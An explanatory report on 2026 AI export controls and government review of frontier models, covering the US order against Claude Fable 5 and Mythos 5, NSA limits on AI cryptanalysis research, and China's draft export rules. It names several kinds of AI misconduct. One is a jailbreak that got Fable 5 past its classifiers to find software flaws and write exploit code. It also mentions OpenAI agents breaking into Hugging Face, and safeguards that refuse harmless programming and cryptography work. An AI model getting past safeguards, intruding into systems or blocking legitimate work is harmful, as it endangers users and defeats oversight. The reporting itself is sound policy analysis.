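On 16 October 2026 China's government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to its list of banned or restricted exports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft excludes access through websites, apps and other hosted services, and anything already in the public domain. Open-source exports would still need a licence, but the draft promises a simpler process. China's concern is the transfer of the technology itself, whereas the American order in June applied to foreigners' use of hosted models.

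Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the details come mainly from a social-media account linked to CCTV, the state broadcaster. The controls would cover a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than two trillion parameters (weights), or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The rules would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

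The first of these limits would become outdated, as the old supercomputer ratings did. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with under 3 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. The top-ten limit would stay current because it moves with the frontier, which makes it a form of lead control. Developers will probably be free to export a model as capable as this year's top ten once enough better models exist.

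In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says the draft is a regular revision and does not target any country. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply but is not doing so now. Later events support that reading. Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out, and within a week the CCTV-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

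Chinese companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Some large companies would lose less than others, because ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed and Alibaba has held back its Qwen 3 Max model.

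If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, the main effect on the public would be a delay. On Raschka's figures, without Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals, the best open model would be Amazon's Ergo or something close to it, and the gap would be 177 days instead of 93, a difference of 12 weeks. The delay could grow, because American developers of open models learn from Chinese releases and might publish less if they no longer had to compete with them.

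## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and government review of new models

A company can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The US Commerce Department relied on this when it sent Anthropic a letter on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026. Within hours, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable models, were offline everywhere. They were back in less than three weeks, but the government's review of new models before release, which the letter made much harder to refuse, has lasted longer.

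### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got past them would probably still be some way from anything dangerous.

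The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to forbid Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It came with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

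The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic shut out Americans too because that was the only sure way to obey it that evening. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and an American business with an account may employ foreigners.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could use it too, but that Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first,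 presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more organisations at home and abroad, though the law no longer required it to.

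### Two accounts of the bypass

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. A report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, prompted the letter. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

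David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that officials turned to export law reluctantly, after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws.

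Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but all the models are publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

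The tests are good evidence that this bypass gave hackers nothing they couldn't already get, but they don't show that the next one would be as harmless. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also admits that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The government therefore had a real risk to worry about, even if it picked a weak example. But a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

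Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but insisted the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that makes such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

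To stop the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. But Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline at a few hours' notice.

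### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department had also used to stop sales of particular chips to China. According to Mayer Brown, he cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground addresses Lutnick's fear, but his order was broader and shut out Canadians along with everyone else.

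A more basic question is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. A user in Toronto types a question and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The deemed-export rule covers a foreigner inside the United States only if someone releases technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The department had also told companies, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export.

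The department could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exempt object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. This reply is good but perhaps not decisive, because competitors apparently distill models on a large scale.

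Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another theory. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build a hacking tool might qualify, and Anthropic plainly releases its models' answers to users. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build.

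A control on the weights would have a much stronger legal basis, because the weights are the actual technology. A control limited to weights would hardly have affected customers, who never receive them. It would mainly have locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take this as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power. The department's own earlier opinions also suggest that it did, though a bill that has passed only one chamber does not settle what the existing law means.

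No judge has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once the models were back. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes this from the side of Legion's lawyers. The government had avoided a final ruling on encryption code in much the same way.

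This leaves the department free to try again. Another company that received such a letter would have good arguments against it, but would have to switch off its model before making them. Legion took 11 days to file its complaint, and the episode ended a week after that.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump had already set up a way for the government to see new models early. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to design a review that would work like this:

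1. Officials devise a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases it to trusted partners, which it has selected together with the government.

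The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. Much of the rest of the order covers how to use that time. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence. The Treasury is to run a clearinghouse in which companies and officials share the flaws they find and coordinate repairs. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

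The NSA is a logical choice for the central role because few organisations know more about hacking. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it may not want defenders to repair every flaw that a new model can find. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their own staff. The government therefore controls access to these models while also being keen to use them itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that government systems holding details of unreleased models would be a target for attackers.

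In his executive order, Trump ruled out using the section on model review as authority for any mandatory licensing of AI. Just Security points out that he could not have created such a system without a statute. Another clause, however, leaves the departments' existing legal powers untouched. Lutnick's letter certainly went against the spirit of the order, and critics have called it a flat contradiction, but his department was relying on export law, which the order had not restricted.

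### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

When its models returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which would consider how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. On that measure, the bypass that set off the order would have scored very low.

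Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. Lutnick's letter of 26 June contains a more open-ended commitment. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter records that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without further detail.

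The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but instead gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date.

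Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but Kessler came close to agreeing with it. Asked what would make the next company come forward, he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI's case is less clear than the think tank suggests. A source told Axios that the company was already working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic, so it might have accepted some delay anyway.

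Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies at the White House in early August and did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not define either clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

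People at the meeting could not photograph the document, and a month later companies were working largely from memory. In Axios's September story *Scoop* (2026), one person involved said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting harm a model causes before release. This was a serious omission, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. A review that begins when a model is almost finished can do little about accidents during its development.

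Open-weight models are exempt from the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them, but the framework could hardly affect the most important ones. It depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

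The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the heads of the leading companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

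So far, the American government reviews models by agreement and can fall back on export law. A company that dislikes the outcome has no published standard to cite and no formal decision to appeal. This makes the system easy to set up and hard to challenge, but a future president could abandon it just as easily. It also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to tell because the list is secret.

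### The Pentagon's blacklist

Since early 2026, the Defense Department had been pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on Claude. During contract negotiations it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Lutnick's complaint in June was nearly the opposite, that Anthropic's limits were too weak.

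In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the blacklist. Officials evidently found the model too useful to give up.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results that the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling still stood.

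The quarrel made many people suspicious of the June order. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that safety was at least part of the motive. Still, the order took away a product that people were already using, while OpenAI received a request and a 12-day delay.

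The supply-chain designation has lasted much longer than the export order, probably because it causes the government fewer problems. The Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's competitors, and ordinary customers can still use Claude. This also means the designation does not keep the technology from anyone outside the government. The government can use it to punish a developer or make it more cooperative, but it could support a lockdown only if companies changed their behaviour to avoid being designated.

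### Could the ban have lasted?

The June order shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off within hours. Lutnick needed no new law, published rule or help from a foreign government. Fable 5 ran only on the servers of Anthropic and a few large cloud companies, which were easy to find and had a lot to lose. TechCrunch and others compared the order to the investigation of PGP, which was already running on its users' own computers by the time officials acted.

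It is unclear whether he could have kept it off. Alvin Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget chief for the US intelligence agencies, think such bans are self-defeating because foreign customers will go elsewhere. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to consider open models so that nobody could cut them off.

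They go too far in treating all three releases as responses to the order. Leading models take too long to train for the order to have prompted their development, so it can have changed only their timing and advertising. They also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and OpenRouter's users are probably unusually willing to switch models. Neither the releases nor the traffic figures show how many customers Anthropic lost.

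The order still plausibly damaged trust. A hospital or bank that builds its systems around a foreign model needs to know that the model will remain available, and in June it learned that an American official could remove it without warning. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic's power over its own models. Allied governments also lost a tool they had been using to defend their networks.

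The order would have hurt American developers too if it had lasted. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers out of their own models, but this overstates the problem because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, losing even a fifth of the engineers would severely handicap a developer, which may be why the 26 June letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff before the public.

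Lutnick said he lifted the ban after 18 days because Anthropic had reduced the risk, and the company had in fact changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. Both motives probably mattered, and nobody outside the negotiations can say which mattered more. The ban's short duration therefore doesn't show that it collapsed under its costs. The order seems to have worked as a way to extract concessions, but it was never tested as a lasting control.

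A future ban could be less disruptive. With a few months' notice, companies could check customers' identities, as banks do, and exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans. They could also limit a model to a small group of trusted partners from the start, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5 before any official told it to. Delaying a wider release annoys people far less than withdrawing a model they already rely on, and a government could probably impose such delays for months at a time.

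Even a well-run ban would lose its value as substitutes improved. Someone with bad intentions may already have preferred GLM-5.2 to Fable 5 in June because it was less likely to refuse, even though it was less capable. By November, foreigners could download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free and get the hacking abilities that a ban on Mythos 5 would have been meant to withhold.

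## Limits on code-breaking research, 1977–1981 and 2026

The June order kept people from using two finished models. By that autumn the NSA was trying to limit research too. It asked American AI companies to stop looking for new ways to break encryption, and they apparently did. The agency had tried to restrain this kind of research once before, by university mathematicians in the late 1970s. The mathematicians kept publishing, and the agency settled for asking to see their papers first.

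### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society to which he belonged. He warned that cryptography counted as a munition under the export rules, so authors might need a licence before they published papers or spoke at conferences with foreigners present. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters soon found out. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate inquiry accepted this.

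The letter frightened people anyway. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had just invented RSA, a public-key method that is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the two large prime factors of a published number. *Scientific American* had offered its readers a free copy of their report, and thousands wrote in. MIT held up the mailing for months while it considered the legal risk. That October, Martin Hellman presented his students' work for them at a Cornell University conference because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be easier to defend. The government did not prosecute anyone.

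In 1978 the U.S. government used a stronger law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid patent applicants to disclose an invention, even one they developed with their own money. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years. That April the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly. Officials lifted Davida's order after about two months and the other after about six.

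Export law was not much help to the NSA either. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to make private researchers get a licence before publishing their ideas about cryptography. Judge Fletcher reached a similar conclusion in the Bernstein case 21 years later.

### Asking to see the papers first

Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, tried persuasion instead. In a January 1979 speech he made the agency's case in public, which no NSA director had done before. He worried that published research would help foreign governments break American codes and make codes the NSA could not break. He thought Congress might have to give the government some power over such publications.

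The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with members from both sides. In February 1981 the group rejected compulsory controls and proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them, and the agency would ask for changes if it saw a danger. An author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee or publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

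Accounts differ, but authors seem to have submitted at most a couple of hundred papers for review during the 1980s, and the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. Nobody can count the papers that authors toned down or never wrote because of the review.

The arrangement faded because it gave neither side much. Authors who ignored it faced no penalty, researchers abroad had no reason to take part, and the basic ideas of public-key cryptography had already been published. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had kept quiet at Cornell. Reviewers already had copies, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer who posted it on the internet. By then the government was relying mainly on export limits, which applied to products rather than papers.

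### Three companies stop work

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials asked them to pause, partly because they feared China would steal the results.

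On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that weakened some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could in theory break RSA and elliptic curves quickly. The NSA's reason for hurrying was that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

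The announcement did not identify the weakened methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

A method can become much weaker and still be safe for the moment. The best published attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose someone found one that took only 2¹⁰⁰. It would be 268 million times faster, but a machine that did 90 billion steps a second, like the EFF's DES cracker, would still need about 450 billion years. The trouble is that a first improvement often leads to others. (These figures are only an illustration, since the companies have not said how large the real weakness is.)

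OpenAI and Anthropic gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The findings did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the results, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

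The next day Reuters reported the rules that the NSA was considering. The story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, ran in The Jerusalem Post and cited two unnamed sources. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to limit how far customers could probe encryption for flaws, and the NSA might see any significant finding first. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

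In a podcast broadcast the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees what, and when.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology and said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research. The denial therefore doesn't contradict the main claim in the reports.

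Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, went further than the reported rules that day by suggesting that some dangerous AI abilities, including the ability to break encryption, be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. As of 8 December the NSA had published no rule, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

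### Why companies are easier to stop than professors

A mathematician in 1977 needed paper, a library and perhaps some time on a university computer, so the NSA would have had to watch dozens of campuses to limit the research. The AI work in 2026 depends on unreleased models that run in the data centres of a few companies, so officials could pause much of the most advanced work by contacting three companies.

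These companies also need the government's goodwill more than a tenured professor does. They want contracts and permission to release their next models, which the NSA helps review, and they all saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Fear may not be the whole explanation, since Altman seems to agree with the policy. But Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated by the pause, according to a source in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

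Because the companies complied before any rule existed, a court has little to review. Davida, by contrast, had received an order naming him, and Bernstein could challenge a regulation. The First Amendment limits what the government may forbid, but it does not stop a company from dropping a research project after an informal conversation with officials. If officials made clearances compulsory, they would probably face the objection that the Justice Department raised in 1978.

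The companies can also control what their customers do. In the 1980s the NSA could only ask an author for a finished paper, whereas the developer of a hosted model can refuse to help with the research from the start. Anthropic introduced such a restriction on 8 December in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security depends. The ban applies even to customers it has vetted for cybersecurity work.

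Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, describes the likely damage in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026). Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits they may block harmless work on new encryption methods, number theory and the theory of computation. Even so few sessions could be a large share of cryptographers' use. Some of Grubbs's colleagues say models now refuse ordinary academic requests they would have accepted a few weeks earlier.

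He fears that the NSA could "win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". That is possible, but so far the restrictions cover models from a few companies, and cryptographers can still work without those models or use open-weight ones. The NSA would gain more power over the field if the restricted models became so much better than everything else that nobody could compete without them.

### How long mathematics stays secret

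Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The history of cryptography mostly supports him, though a secret can last for years.

Researchers at Britain's GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1969 and 1974 and kept them classified. Diffie and Hellman published their own work in 1976, and the RSA team followed in 1977, so the British had the mathematics to themselves for only a few years. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, long after the secrecy had ceased to matter.

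The NSA had more success keeping research secret at IBM. In 1974 the IBM engineers designing the cipher that became DES understood a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter the scrambled result. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. It stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in Israel and published it around 1990. During that time, other designers unknowingly made ciphers that it could break.

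This is the best precedent for what the NSA wants now, because a company made the discovery and kept quiet at the agency's urging. But few people outside government were looking for such attacks in 1974. In 2026, two companies separately found weaknesses within the same few months. Even if they did not find exactly the same ones, a third group with similar models could probably find something too. The announcement will also have encouraged others to look, since they now know there is something to find.

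Clearances could not prevent this. They would mainly affect American companies' staff, many of whom are foreign and might have to stop working on results they had found themselves. Researchers in China would be free to continue. By some estimates, China's best models are only about 90 days behind American ones. That figure compares released models, though, and the American companies made these discoveries with unreleased ones. Reproducing the work may also take a lot of compute, which China has less of. Both should lengthen the delay, but probably by months rather than anything like 16 years.

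### Defenders need the findings too

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding encryption flaws would leave Americans more exposed, because people have to understand an attack to know which systems it threatens and what to use instead. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, makes a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic cited her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

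Code-breaking research is most needed on post-quantum methods, which governments are urging everyone to adopt, though most have had far less scrutiny than RSA. Cryptographers had studied SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, for years before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Several of the new standards depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Castro writes that Anthropic's recent lattice research has raised questions about how much safety margin some lattice-based methods have. Anthropic's new policy also bars attacks on post-quantum methods. If other developers do the same, the world could move to new encryption without testing it with the best available tools.

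If the NSA saw findings first, it could also keep a flaw for its own use, and outsiders could not easily tell. Cryptographers have reason to be suspicious after Dual_EC.

Still, there is a good case for a short delay before the details of an attack become public. Knodel argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes much longer, so it would be reckless to publish a working attack immediately.

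That argument supports withholding a method, which a company can do while still searching for others. The case for pausing the search itself depends on the risk of theft. If foreign spies can get into an AI company, each new attack the company discovers may help them before defenders can respond. The NSA presumably knows more than outsiders about how likely this is. But a pause also gives up the chance to find a flaw before a rival does, and it becomes less useful as foreign models improve.

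The head start could be just long enough for the best-prepared companies to switch to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind, one that matches the best released model of October 2026 should appear between January and May 2027, and one that matches the unreleased models should appear somewhat later. Hospitals that depend on old equipment will probably not have finished switching by then, and nobody can protect messages that foreign agencies have already recorded.

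## Proposals for permanent control, and the idea of using AI to enforce it

The pause in code-breaking research may gain only months. Leicht thinks governments could control AI for much longer, because they could use the best AI systems to enforce the limits. Others have drafted treaties and inspection schemes meant to last for years or decades. Nobody has tried any of this, so the evidence comes from the designers' estimates and from how older controls fared.

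### Leicht's argument

Leicht's essay appeared in August 2026, two months after the order against Anthropic. His argument has four steps:

1. States do not let private groups hold power that rivals their own armies and police. Powerful models that anyone can download would give people that kind of power, so governments will step in.
2. Encryption escaped because officials had nothing to get hold of. AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, so officials can get hold of it.
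3. A government that controls the chips and the best models can use those models to watch developers who are catching up, to pull further ahead of them, and to monitor how people make and use chips.
4. Control can therefore entrench itself, even though technology normally spreads as it gets cheaper.

The third step separates AI from every technology in the earlier cases. An AI model might help an inspector find a hidden data centre, whereas enriched uranium is no help in finding a hidden centrifuge. Leicht adds that the argument works only for people who expect AI to become truly powerful.

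Leicht expects the lockdown to arrive piecemeal. He expects an incident to frighten officials into imposing drastic controls, and critics to force them to retreat but leave some of the controls in place. The June order fits this pattern well, since the ban lasted 18 days and the review of new models continued after it ended. He thinks cloud companies will eventually have to ask permission before they host a model, and developers before they release one.

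He dislikes the likely result, in which intelligence agencies or political appointees would decide in secret who gets the best AI and outsiders could no longer check their judgement. He would accept much more misuse to let more of the world take part. But he thinks the case for control is too persuasive to defeat, so he wants to soften the controls. He would have Congress pass a modest law soon, keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers, and build up independent evaluators who are better than the NSA at testing models.

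### Whether it needs China

Leicht's first two steps apply well to American companies, but much less to anyone else. He observes that the leading open models are Chinese, and treats this mostly as an excuse Washington will use against open models. It also limits Washington's power, because Chinese companies can publish models that American companies are not allowed to publish.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people. The paper estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but let others carry on, it estimates that the next developer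 would probably need a couple of years.

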